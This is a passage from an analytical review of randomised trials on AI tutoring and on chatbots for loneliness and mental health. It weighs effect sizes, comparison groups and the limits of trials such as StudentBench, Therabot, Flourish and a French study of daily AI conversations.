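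De Simone and colleagues equate the gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That figure is large partly because pupils there learn so little in an ordinary year. Even if the comparison uses the programme's largest effect, 0.31 SD on a test that included questions about AI and computers, it implies that an ordinary year adds only about 0.2 SD.

The forecast that a full year of sessions would add 1.2 to 2.2 SD is much less certain. It extrapolates linearly from the finding that each extra day of attendance was associated with 0.031 SD more learning. Pupils chose how often to attend, and the keenest would probably have learned more anyway. Gains may also slow after the first few weeks.

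Google's LearnLM team found a similar effect in Sierra Leone, where teachers used Gemini in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Contractor and Reyes estimated the effect at 0.26 SD across 1,423 pupils. Pupils there also worked in pairs on tasks a teacher had set, so neither trial shows what would happen if a school simply gave pupils a chatbot.

### AI and human tutors for the GRE

Many American graduate schools ask applicants to take the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test of mathematics and verbal reasoning, and some applicants pay for private tutoring. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared human tutors with 13 AI tutors in summer 2026. Each AI tutor was an ordinary language model with brief instructions. The 2,383 students took a 27-question test, spent an hour either with a tutor or watching unrelated educational videos, and then took a second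 test with new questions and no help.

AI tutoring raised scores by 6.2 percentage points more than the videos did (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2), which equals between one and two extra correct answers. Students with AI gained 0.6 points less than those with human tutors (90% interval 2.2 points less to 1.0 point more).

Northcutt and colleagues conclude that AI and human tutoring are equivalent, meaning that the whole interval estimate for the difference between them falls within the range of differences they considered too small to matter. They set the limit at 4.1 points in either direction, which is generous because it is two thirds of the benefit of AI tutoring over the videos. The interval itself is more informative than the conclusion of equivalence, and it suggests that AI tutors provide most of the benefit that human tutors do. The researchers could not establish equivalence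 for verbal questions alone.

The interval may be less reliable than it looks. The calculation had only 1.59 degrees of freedom, a rough count of the independent pieces of information behind a margin of error. A number this low probably means that a few human tutors taught many of the sessions, so the human average would depend heavily on those tutors. The researchers also report that the best AI tutor beat the human average in five of seven subject areas. Picking the best of 13 averages after seeing the results favours AI, because some of them will be high by luck.

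The difference in cost is much clearer. An hour with the cheapest model cost about 7 cents in computing, compared with a market rate of $75 for a human tutor. Even if AI is a slightly worse tutor, it may be the only one many applicants can afford.

### The average across trials

Contractor and Reyes also gathered 14 other randomised trials in which students took an unassisted test and the comparison group had no AI. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). This is strong evidence that AI often helps students learn in trials, but the effects varied widely, and included the loss of 0.19 SD among Turkish pupils who practised with plain GPT-4 and a gain of 0.86 SD among undergraduates studying construction engineering.

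All the estimates of 0.40 SD or more come from trials with fewer than 200 students. Small trials produce more extreme results by chance, and researchers may be more likely to publish the large positive ones, so the average could be too high. The average also covers only students, so it leaves out the programmers and online workers who did worse after using AI in the trials by Shen and Tamkin and by Liu, Christian and colleagues.

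### When students can save time

The amount a student learns can be written as a product:

amount learned = learning per minute × minutes of study

The Middlebury trial held study time constant, so its 28% gain is a gain in learning per minute. If learning grows in proportion to study time, students with AI would learn as much as they would without it in 78% of the usual time (1 ÷ 1.28), and less if they cut their study time further.

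In the Chinese county, pupils who used AI finished an assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64, a cut of 30%. If AI also raised their learning per minute by 28%, as in the Middlebury study, they would still learn 10% less overall (1.28 × 0.70 = 0.90). Both studies could therefore be sound, with the same chatbot increasing learning in a laboratory but reducing it at home.

This is only an illustration, because learning isn't proportional to time. The first half hour on a topic probably teaches more than the second, so halving that hour would cut learning by less than half. But the students who save the most time are probably those who have AI do the work, and they are unlikely to learn 28% more per minute. Contractor and Reyes warn against concluding that wider use of AI would raise learning, because students outside a laboratory decide how long to study.

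*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a review for Stanford University by Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026), includes a trial in which students did save time (Barcaui, 2025). Barcaui assigned 85 Brazilian business students to prepare a presentation with either ChatGPT or traditional resources. The ChatGPT group reported preparing for 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for the other group, and did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. The result fits the explanation based on time, but ChatGPT also changed how the students studied, so the trial can't show how much of the loss came from spending less time.

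AI can also take up time that students would have spent practising, so two groups that study for the same length of time may do different amounts of practice. Walker and colleagues describe a trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) with 6,997 American pupils on a mathematics platform. The pupils who had an AI tutor for hints and explanations worked more slowly, completed fewer questions and did no better overall on a later test.

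However, study time doesn't explain all the results. In Turkey, pupils practised in class sessions of a set length, and those who used plain GPT-4 still did worse on the exam.

### What the comparison group did

*StudentBench* shows how much the effect of AI tutoring depends on what it is compared with. An hour of it was 6.2 points better than unrelated videos and 0.6 points worse than a human tutor. Neither comparison shows whether it is better than an hour with a practice book, which many applicants would otherwise use.

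The Nigerian trial similarly leaves open how much of the gain came from the chatbot. Pupils who won the lottery were offered up to 18 hours of supervised English practice and attended 72% of it on average, while those who lost had no extra lessons. Any well-organised 18 hours of practice might have produced some of the gain. De Simone and colleagues cite an after-school programme in India that used older educational software and raised scores by 0.37 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Hindi over four and a half months. The combined effect of the chatbot and the extra lessons is still the useful measure for a school with nothing else to offer after class.

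Other trials in the review by Walker and colleagues compared AI with more demanding alternatives:

| Students | AI tool | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 American high-school pupils | Adapted textbook with quizzes and feedback | Ordinary digital textbook | AI better, also 3 to 7 days later |
| 124 adults with a biology major | Chatbot with text and pictures | Searching a textbook | No detectable difference |
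| 391 German pupils | Feedback on essays | Teachers' feedback | No detectable difference |
| 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15 | Chatbot alone | Taking notes | Notes better |

In these four trials, AI did best against a passive alternative and worst against note-taking, which makes pupils select and rephrase what they read. Four trials with different tools and ages can't establish a rule, but the pattern fits the idea that AI helps people learn when it makes them do more mental work, not when it does that work for them.

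Contractor and Reyes used a fairly demanding comparison, because their control group could search the web and had to write the essay. The gain they found is therefore more impressive than an equal gain over a control group that watched unrelated videos. The University of Maryland trial, by contrast, may partly have compared one AI tool with another.

### Whether the AI explains or answers

Researchers can randomly assign students to be steered toward different ways of using the same AI, which avoids relying on the students' own choices. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. The last two figures in the third column are one group's result minus the other's, and a dash means there is no reported comparison with studying without AI.

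| Students and subject | How researchers steered them | Steered versus ordinary AI (SD) | Steered AI versus no AI (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish pupils, mathematics | Hints instead of answers | +0.18 | −0.01 |
| Undergraduates, construction engineering | A set sequence of prompts | +0.78 | +0.86 |
| University students, econometrics | Written guidance | +0.22 | – |
| English pupils, reading | Taking notes while using the chatbot | +0.13 to +0.14 | – |
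| Munich students, programming | A tutor that guides step by step | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Nottingham students, Esperanto | Written guidance | −0.16 | −0.12 |

Four of the six trials found gains. This is better evidence than that from the seven Middlebury students who delegated work to AI, because students in the trials didn't choose their own groups. But the third column compares two ways of using AI, so it can't show that either is better than studying without it. In Turkey, the hints only brought pupils back to the level of those with a textbook.

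The largest gain, in the engineering experiment by Hou and colleagues (2026), comes from 95 students in three groups. With about 32 students in each group, luck could easily move the result by half a standard deviation in either direction. The gain among the English pupils may have little to do with how they used the chatbot, because note-taking alone also beat the chatbot alone. Guidance helped in the econometrics experiment by Gallegos, but Nottingham students given similar advice in the trial by Franco and colleagues (2026) pasted fewer questions into ChatGPT and scored no higher, so changing how students use AI doesn't always improve their scores.

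Walker and colleagues report on a newer trial in which Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5 on a set of tasks. Some students received the correct answer and an explanation at once, while others first got encouragement and hints. Contrary to what teachers might expect, the students who saw the answer immediately did better on the test afterwards, although those given hints felt they had worked harder and more independently.

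These results are easier to reconcile if an AI's answer harms learning mainly when it replaces the student's own attempt. Feedback normally follows an attempt, so Cao and colleagues' students probably had their own work to compare with the explanation. The Turkish pupils could ask for an answer before trying, and the answers they got were often wrong.

Requiring students to make an attempt before using AI doesn't reliably help them learn. In a trial with German university students by Fischer and colleagues (2025), an AI tutor raised exam scores by 0.34 SD when it was available throughout. When students had to read alone for the first ten minutes, the gain was only 0.13 SD and not significant. Those students also had much less time with the tutor, since the whole session lasted 25 minutes.

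### Tests without AI, and tests later on

*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by OpenAI and Bocconi University that shows why it matters how researchers test students. In November 2025, 1,053 first-year students in 13 classes wrote up to 180 words of advice on getting more graduates to know about and use the university's merchandise shop. The researchers randomly assigned each class to have ChatGPT, a short training game in causal reasoning, both or neither.

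ChatGPT raised the ratings of this advice by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from an estimated 2.09 in the control group. It also made the advice more like that of experts. But students wrote the advice with ChatGPT open and never took a test without it, so the result is comparable to the practice scores in Turkey rather than the exam scores. Asirvatham and colleagues say they can't tell whether students learned anything or only obtained better output.

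The training game didn't improve the ratings, but it changed the advice. Trained students more often explained why a proposal would work and when it would fail, and did so just as much when they had ChatGPT. The researchers take this as a sign that people keep using a skill even when they could hand over the task. That is possible, but the researchers had told the trained students to apply the method, and a student could have passed that instruction on to ChatGPT.

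According to Contractor and Reyes, an older trial by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) taught programming to 69 children aged 10 to 17 over ten sessions. During training, children with an AI code generator did 1.67 SD better than those without one. When the same children took an unassisted test straight afterwards, the difference was −0.05 SD. The training results alone would have suggested a large gain in learning.

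The Middlebury and Turkish trials reached opposite results even though both tested participants without AI, so unassisted testing doesn't explain the disagreement. The delay before the test might matter more. If struggling makes learning last, the harm from AI should grow over time and the gains should fade. The AI group's lead in the Middlebury trial did shrink within a week, but chance could explain the drop. In the children's programming trial, the AI group was 0.41 SD ahead at modifying code a week later, which points the other way, though the result was marginal.

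### What the Stanford review concludes

Stanford's AI Hub for Education published the review by Walker and colleagues on 10 November 2026. It covers 52 papers with strong evidence about cause and effect, up from 20 in March, and 42 of them study AI tools for students. Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when it produces work for them, but that neither use has consistent effects. They also find that AI often makes learning more enjoyable for students without increasing how much they learn.

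The reviewers' conclusion is reasonable, but they reach it by describing which studies found significant effects, without averaging the effects. This gives too much weight to small studies that found nothing. Five of the new trials had between 20 and 50 participants, too few to detect an effect of 0.2 SD. When a trial that small finds no difference, AI may still have helped or harmed learning by an amount that would matter to a school.

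The evidence is also limited where parents and teachers most need it. Only five of the 28 new studies of tools for students took place in American schools, and the review found no good evidence on whether gains last more than a few weeks. AI may even affect pupils who never use it. In a Turkish trial with 193 teachers, pupils were less motivated if their teachers received an AI assistant for lesson planning and other tasks, although average test scores did not change.

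### A trial that could separate the explanations

Most of these trials differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't reveal which difference matters. A single trial could vary study time and the type of AI independently. Students in a real course would do their weekly assignments in a supervised room, with a textbook and worked solutions, and a lottery would place each of them in one of six groups:

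| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot that explains but doesn't write answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must stay for the full hour | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
| May leave when finished | Group 4 | Group 5 | Group 6 |

Everyone would take an unassisted test at the end of the term and another several months later. If AI does harm mainly by cutting study time, the ordinary chatbot should help students who have to stay and hurt those who may leave. If being given answers does the harm, students with the ordinary chatbot should fall behind those with the explaining one even when both groups stay the full hour. If AI looks good only because trials compare it with weak alternatives, neither chatbot should beat the textbook and worked solutions.

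The trial would have to be large, because it compares one difference with another. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting that the ordinary chatbot's effect is 0.2 SD worse when students may leave early. With n students in each group and scores measured in SDs, the standard error of that comparison is 2 ÷ √n, and the effect has to be about 2.8 times as large:

n = (2 × 2.8 ÷ 0.2)² = 784

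Six groups would need about 4,700 students. If earlier grades explain half the variation in scores, adjusting for them would reduce this to about 2,350, roughly a third as many as Oreopoulos and colleagues recruited.

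## The case that chatbots relieve loneliness and distress

Many people who tell a chatbot about a break-up or a sleepless night say they feel better afterwards. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions of why people turn to chatbots for support. Users valued being able to talk at any hour, anonymously, without being judged or burdening anyone. For example, someone who has already phoned a friend three times this week may feel more comfortable opening a chatbot than phoning again.

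Clinicians who build therapy chatbots add that many patients have no access to a therapist. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the researcher Nicholas Jacobson estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. He thinks software could reach people who would otherwise get no care, though he doesn't think it can replace in-person care.

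Users' enthusiasm is weak evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that 19.5% of App Store reviews of Replika, a companion chatbot, mentioned loneliness. Those reviews averaged 4.73 stars, compared with 3.96 for the rest. But lonely people may rate such apps more generously, and people who gave up after a day may never have written a review. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran experiments.

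### Fifteen minutes of company

In April 2023 the researchers recruited 601 people online and assigned each to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. The chatbot, called Jessie, used a version of GPT-3 instructed to be interesting and very talkative. Participants rated how lonely they felt on a 100-point scale just before and after the 15 minutes.

| How people spent 15 minutes | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
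|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that, of the alternatives tested, only talking to a person relieved loneliness as well as the chatbot did, but the groups were too small to support much of that conclusion. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of nearly 7 points in either direction for the difference between the chatbot and the person. The chatbot beat YouTube by 3.7 points, with an interval from about −1 to 8, so the experiment doesn't establish that talking to the chatbot was better than watching videos. The person was also a stranger doing the same paid task,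 and a friend might have helped more.

The advantage over doing nothing is much clearer, at 11.7 points, but 4.9 of those points came from the idle group becoming lonelier. The researchers had told this group to sit alone with their thoughts, without a phone or a pet, which few people would choose to do when they feel lonely.

*Can AI make us less lonely?*, De Freitas's article for general readers in To Vima, reports that loneliness fell by 20 "percentage points" with the AI companion and 19 with a person. These are relative falls, because the companion's 20 is a 6.8-point drop from a starting score of 33.5.

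A later experiment with 713 people asked about loneliness only afterwards, to check whether asking beforehand had influenced the answers. People who had talked to Jessie scored 25.6 for loneliness, compared with 36.9 for those given a chatbot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion, a difference of 0.40 SD. The earlier questionnaire therefore probably doesn't explain the lower scores, but spending 15 minutes with a program that refuses most requests could have irritated the comparison group.

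### Whether feeling heard explains the relief

De Freitas and colleagues think that companion chatbots relieve loneliness mainly by making people feel heard, which means feeling that someone seems to understand them and respond with attention and respect. They tested this with 1,381 people and three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring version of the chatbot Jessie and by 2.1 points with an assistant told to be formal and unemotional. It rose by 0.5 points with a chatbot limited to grammar and sums, but that change was not statistically significant. On a 100-point scale of feeling heard, the caring chatbot scored 70.6, the formal assistant 24.9 and the limited chatbot 11.5.

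The researchers then estimated how much of Jessie's advantage over the assistant came from feeling heard, using a method called mediation analysis:

relief due to feeling heard = extra feeling heard × relief per point of feeling heard

Jessie's users scored 45.8 points higher on feeling heard, and each point was associated with about 0.13 points more relief. Multiplying these figures gives about 6.1 points, out of a total advantage of 6.6.

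The lottery determined which chatbot people talked to, so Jessie probably made people feel more heard. The 0.13 is less certain because it comes from comparing people who had the same chatbot but felt heard to different degrees. Participants answered both sets of questions straight after the chat, and anyone who had simply enjoyed it might have given cheerful answers to both. The 6.1 points could therefore be too high.

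Further experiments make two rival explanations, distraction and disclosing one's feelings, look less likely. The Journal of Consumer Research version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that neither can account for the effect alone. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a summary of a talk by De Freitas, chatting reduced loneliness more than journaling did.

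### Relief now and loneliness next week

All these experiments measured how lonely people felt within minutes of a chat. A person can feel better at that moment and be just as lonely the next morning. As a rough formula:

average change over a day = drop after the chat × share of the day it lasts

If a drop of 6 points lasted for one of a person's 16 waking hours, it would lower that day's average loneliness by about 0.4 points. Nobody knows how long the drop lasts, but a week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues gives some indication.

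In April 2024, one group talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day, while a control group only reported its loneliness once a day. The main analysis covers the 314 people in the chatbot group and 362 in the control group who completed all seven days. Loneliness fell after every daily chat, from 36.6 to 30.7 on average, but had mostly risen again by the next day. The control group averaged about 36 over the week, so people arriving for their daily chat were about as lonely as people who had no chatbot. Loneliness declined over the week in both groups, and the researchers suspect this was because the daily check-ins felt supportive.

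The 2024 draft describes the chatbot as reducing loneliness "over the course of a week", whereas the published abstract refers to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". The published wording fits the data better and is easier to reconcile with a two-week trial of 296 students, described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. In that trial, a supportive chatbot reduced loneliness no more than a daily one-sentence journal entry did.

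De Freitas has also reported that the loneliest people benefited most, which would strengthen the case considerably because they have the most to gain. But unusually lonely people tend to become somewhat less lonely even without a chatbot, so they need to be compared with equally lonely people who didn't use one.

Brief relief can still be worth having, particularly when someone is distressed at three in the morning. Finding out whether it leads to any larger benefit requires longer trials that measure how people feel at times unrelated to their chats.

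### Therabot and clinical symptoms

Therabot is a chatbot that Jacobson's laboratory at Dartmouth trained on dialogues written to follow established psychotherapy. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, tested it with 210 American adults who had clinically significant depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 people to use the app and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users to chat every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

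Dartmouth's announcement emphasises a 51% fall in depressive symptoms, a 31% fall in anxiety and a 19% fall in concerns about weight and body image. These percentages describe how the Therabot users changed, without subtracting the change on the waiting list. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an outside appraisal, gives both groups' results on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27:

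| Time since start | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | −6.1 | −2.6 | −3.5 |
| 8 weeks | −7.9 | −4.2 | −3.7 |

People on the waiting list improved about half as much as those given Therabot. The 3.7-point difference is still a substantial benefit, and it concerns symptoms over weeks, unlike De Freitas and colleagues' results. At eight weeks, the Therabot group's anxiety was also 0.79 SD lower than that of the waiting-list group (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.26), and its weight concerns were 0.63 SD lower (0.07 to 1.18). Only seven people dropped out.

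Jacobson describes the benefits as comparable to those of the best outpatient therapy. The trial had no group that saw a therapist, so the comparison relies on other studies, whose patients and control groups may have differed. Participants also knew whether they had the app, and they rated their own symptoms.

Jacobson and Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, have a financial interest in the results. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that they co-founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the chatbot into use.

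### The Flourish trial

Flourish is an app for people whether or not they are ill. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they feel, talks with them and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the app in autumn 2024 with 486 undergraduates at two American universities and a community college. They randomly assigned students to receive the app immediately or join a waiting list, and asked those with the app to use it at least two days a week for six weeks.

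| Outcome | Students with the app, compared with the waiting list |
|---|---|
| Positive feelings | 0.33 SD higher after six weeks |
| Loneliness | Fell in both groups, slightly more with the app |
| Belonging and resilience | Rose with the app, roughly steady without it |
| Mindfulness and flourishing (a sense of meaning, engagement and good relationships) | Steady with the app, fell without it |
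| Closeness to the university | No clear difference |
| Negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress, academic confidence | No detectable difference |

The lack of an effect on depression and anxiety is unsurprising, because most of the students had few symptoms to relieve. The positive results are fragile, because the p-values for the six outcomes that improved all lay between 0.02 and 0.05, and a strict correction for testing eight main outcomes would require a value below about 0.006. Six results in the same direction are more convincing than one, though a student who feels cheerful on the day of the survey will probably give more positive answers to all six sets of questions.

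Even if the app did reduce loneliness, Sunnie's companionship may not have been the reason. Cachia and colleagues suspect that the suggestions to do things with other people contributed.

Julie Cachia and Xuan Zhao work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, while De Freitas advises it and owns shares. The other three authors, who led recruitment and data collection, declared no conflicts of interest. The researchers published their data and code, so others can check the analysis.

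### What a waiting list leaves in the result

Subtracting the waiting list's improvement removes natural recovery, but the difference still contains more than the effect of the treatment's own techniques:

difference from waiting list = effect of the techniques + effect of attention and hope + any harm from waiting

People who receive a new app have something to do, feel looked after and expect to improve, unlike people on a waiting list. *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo* points out that people on the list may also put off helping themselves because treatment is coming, or feel discouraged at having missed out. An active alternative, such as friendly conversation without any therapeutic technique, provides much of the same attention and hope as the app, so a treatment is likely to show a smaller advantage over it than over a waiting list.

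The size of the problem is best documented in depression. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* cites a large analysis in which patients on waiting lists did 0.29 SD worse than those receiving usual care. Therabot's advantage of 3.7 points is roughly 0.6 SD, so a 0.29 SD gap would account for about half of it. This is only a guide, since the analysis covered psychological treatments in general.

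Some studies have no comparison group. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* pools ten studies of older people and reports that loneliness fell by 0.35 SD. This figure is the change in users' loneliness from before they used the agents to after, so it includes any recovery that would have happened without them.

A defender of chatbots can reply that for someone who can't get a therapist, the realistic alternative is no treatment. This is a good argument for offering the app, but it doesn't show that the app needs a therapist's techniques or that it would help more than a cheaper source of attention.

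### From supervised tools to ordinary chatbots

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatMind, a therapy chatbot, with ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned adults who were not in psychiatric treatment to three weekly sessions with one of the two, or to questionnaires only. After three weeks, depression scores had fallen by 2.7 points more with ChatMind and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT than in the questionnaire-only group. Neither chatbot had a clear effect on anxiety or wellbeing.

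The similar results could mean that ChatGPT is as good as a purpose-built tool, or that both helped mainly by giving people attention and a regular time to discuss their problems. They could also be due to chance. Only 92 of the 147 participants completed the final survey, and the interval for the difference between the chatbots ranges from more than 0.4 SD in favour of ChatMind to almost as much in favour of ChatGPT. Some participants came from another app owned by ChatMind's parent company. The researchers told the ChatGPT group to talk about whatever was bothering them as if to a therapy chatbot, which is not how most people use it.

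De Freitas and colleagues' experiments suggest that a general model can provide momentary relief if it is warm, since Jessie was a GPT model with a page of instructions. The assistant that helped so little was instructed to avoid emotion, so ordinary ChatGPT would probably help more.

The Therabot results carry over less easily to people who confide in a general chatbot at home, because they have no staff checking its replies. Staff read Therabot's messages after it sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Heinz says that no generative AI is ready to work alone in mental health, and Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (August 2026) reported that Therabot was still available only in approved studies.

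Other therapy chatbots also have weaker results for anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* found a pooled reduction in depression of 0.40 SD relative to control groups across ten trials, but a pooled effect on anxiety of only 0.03 SD across eight trials, with an interval that excludes effects above 0.15 SD. Therabot's much larger effect on anxiety may reflect its patients' more serious symptoms, its design or its supervision, so chatbots that differ in these ways may not match it.

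## The case that chatbots leave people no better off or lonelier

A chatbot may reduce loneliness more than being on a waiting list does, but no more than a diary, a crossword or a text from a classmate. Several trials have made comparisons like these and followed people for weeks, asking how they felt in general and not only after a chat. Most found no lasting benefit, and some found that people ended up slightly lonelier.

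### A classmate, a chatbot or one sentence a day

In the student trial that UBC Psychology describes, Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues recruited 296 people in their first semester at university, when many have left old friends and haven't yet made new ones. The researchers randomly assigned each student a daily task for two weeks. Some texted another first-semester student chosen at random. Others texted Sam, a chatbot instructed to listen, validate feelings and act as a supportive friend. The rest wrote one sentence in a journal. All the students filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and on day 15.

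Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a classmate and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. On a scale from 20 to 80, a student who began at 40 would end at about 36 after texting a classmate and 39 after texting the chatbot, Sam. Students reported less negative feeling after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but loneliness fell by about the same amount in both groups.

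The amount of conversation doesn't explain the gap, because students in both texting groups sent eight to ten messages a day. Warmth doesn't explain it either. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Sam expressed more empathy than the classmates did, while students showed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li thinks people need to give care as well as receive it. A more mundane explanation is that a classmate can invite you to a study group. A third of the students in the classmate group exchanged contact details at the end, whereas *The human advantage we're not leveraging* (juliafreelandfisher) reports that only 14% of Sam's users kept chatting with it.

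In De Freitas and colleagues' 15-minute experiment, a chatbot did about as well as a stranger, perhaps because strangers had no time to become friends.

However, the trial doesn't cleanly compare a human with a machine. The paired students met briefly in person before they started texting, which may have helped them trust each other. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. If it didn't, that probably made it a worse companion, as it would a human friend.

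The groups were also small, with about 99 students each. If loneliness at the start explains half the variation in loneliness at the end, the margin of error for the difference between Sam and the journal is about ±0.2 SD. Sam could therefore have been modestly better or worse than the journal.

### Three weeks with Replika

A commercial companion might do better than a chatbot built for one experiment. Guingrich and Graziano (*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent screenshots as proof and did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week.

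Word games are a good comparison because they provide a daily routine and something to do on a screen, but no company. Among the 155 people who finished (78 in one group and 77 in the other), the researchers found no significant difference in loneliness or in social health, a scale that covers belonging and satisfaction with other people. But a trial this small had less than a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 SD, so it is better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

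Replika's users did want company more. After one week they averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale of wanting someone to talk to, compared with 1.46 among the word-game players. The gap was similar after two weeks and no longer detectable after three. It's unclear from the trial whether talking to Replika made people keener to see their friends or left them unsatisfied.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.71 by the final survey), but seeing it as humanlike was not significantly correlated with their social health scores. This is a reason to be careful with users' own accounts of a chatbot's effects, which make up much of the case that companions help.

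### Advice that people follow

Many people who take a personal problem to a chatbot want advice rather than company. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested such advice for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, careers or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later.

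Three quarters of the people who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice. By then, this group's average change on a combined measure of mood and mental health was 0.02 lower than that of people who had talked about their hobbies (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). Useful advice should have left them better off than the hobby group, but scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation close to 1, so the interval is compatible with only a tiny benefit. Straight after the conversation, the advice group had been 0.09 lower, perhaps because personal problems are less enjoyable to discuss than hobbies.

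People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but the pattern was just as strong in the control group, where the chatbot had also made suggestions and 59.5% of people had followed them. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated to change things, though a company could easily present their greater improvement as evidence that its chatbot works.

The trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none, because the control group also talked to a chatbot. Wellbeing in both groups had returned roughly to its starting level by the follow-up. One conversation is also much less exposure than months of confiding in a chatbot. In longer trials, Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot made no discernible difference to emotional or social health, and Fang and colleagues found that the kind of chatbot use they assigned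 had no significant effects.

### A month of personal conversations in France

The largest trial found harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group also spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

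In their plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the researchers listed predictions of both benefit and harm. Talking to AI might help people work through their worries or encourage them to brood, and it might strengthen their relationships or take the place of seeing people.

This comparison was weaker than those in the other trials, though, because the control group had no daily task. Going over one's feelings and concerns every day for a month might encourage brooding even in a paper diary. The trial therefore shows that the assignment made people worse off, but not that the AI caused the harm. A control group that kept a diary for the same number of minutes would have helped separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the daily reflection.

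The effect may also be small. Fréget and colleagues planned for 8,000 people to finish the trial, enough to detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, so a statistically significant rise in loneliness could be too small for anyone to notice. People told to confide in a chatbot every day may also start to wonder why they aren't confiding in a person, and rate themselves lonelier as a result. This is less likely to explain the extra dinners eaten alone, although participants reported those themselves too.

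### Two weeks without AI assistants

The trials so far asked people to use a chatbot in ways that many of them would not have chosen. Zhao and colleagues instead took AI away from 625 people who already used it, between May and July 2026. In the survey before the trial, 84.4% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected, and a fifth of participants said they had never used AI for social purposes. If giving up AI made them less lonely, losing an AI companion is unlikely to be the reason.

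The control group also gave up AI, but for one day instead of fourteen. This made the experience of joining the study more similar for the two groups, and gave the control group less reason to feel that they had missed the real experiment. Everyone answered surveys before, during and after the two weeks, along with short daily questions about whom they had seen and what they had done.

| Outcome | Fourteen days without AI, compared with one day (SD) | p-value |
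|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Number of social interactions, from daily reports | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising, from daily reports | +0.13 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Time spent working, from daily reports | −0.05 | 0.58 (not significant) |
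| Loneliness two weeks after resuming AI | −0.16 | 0.02 |

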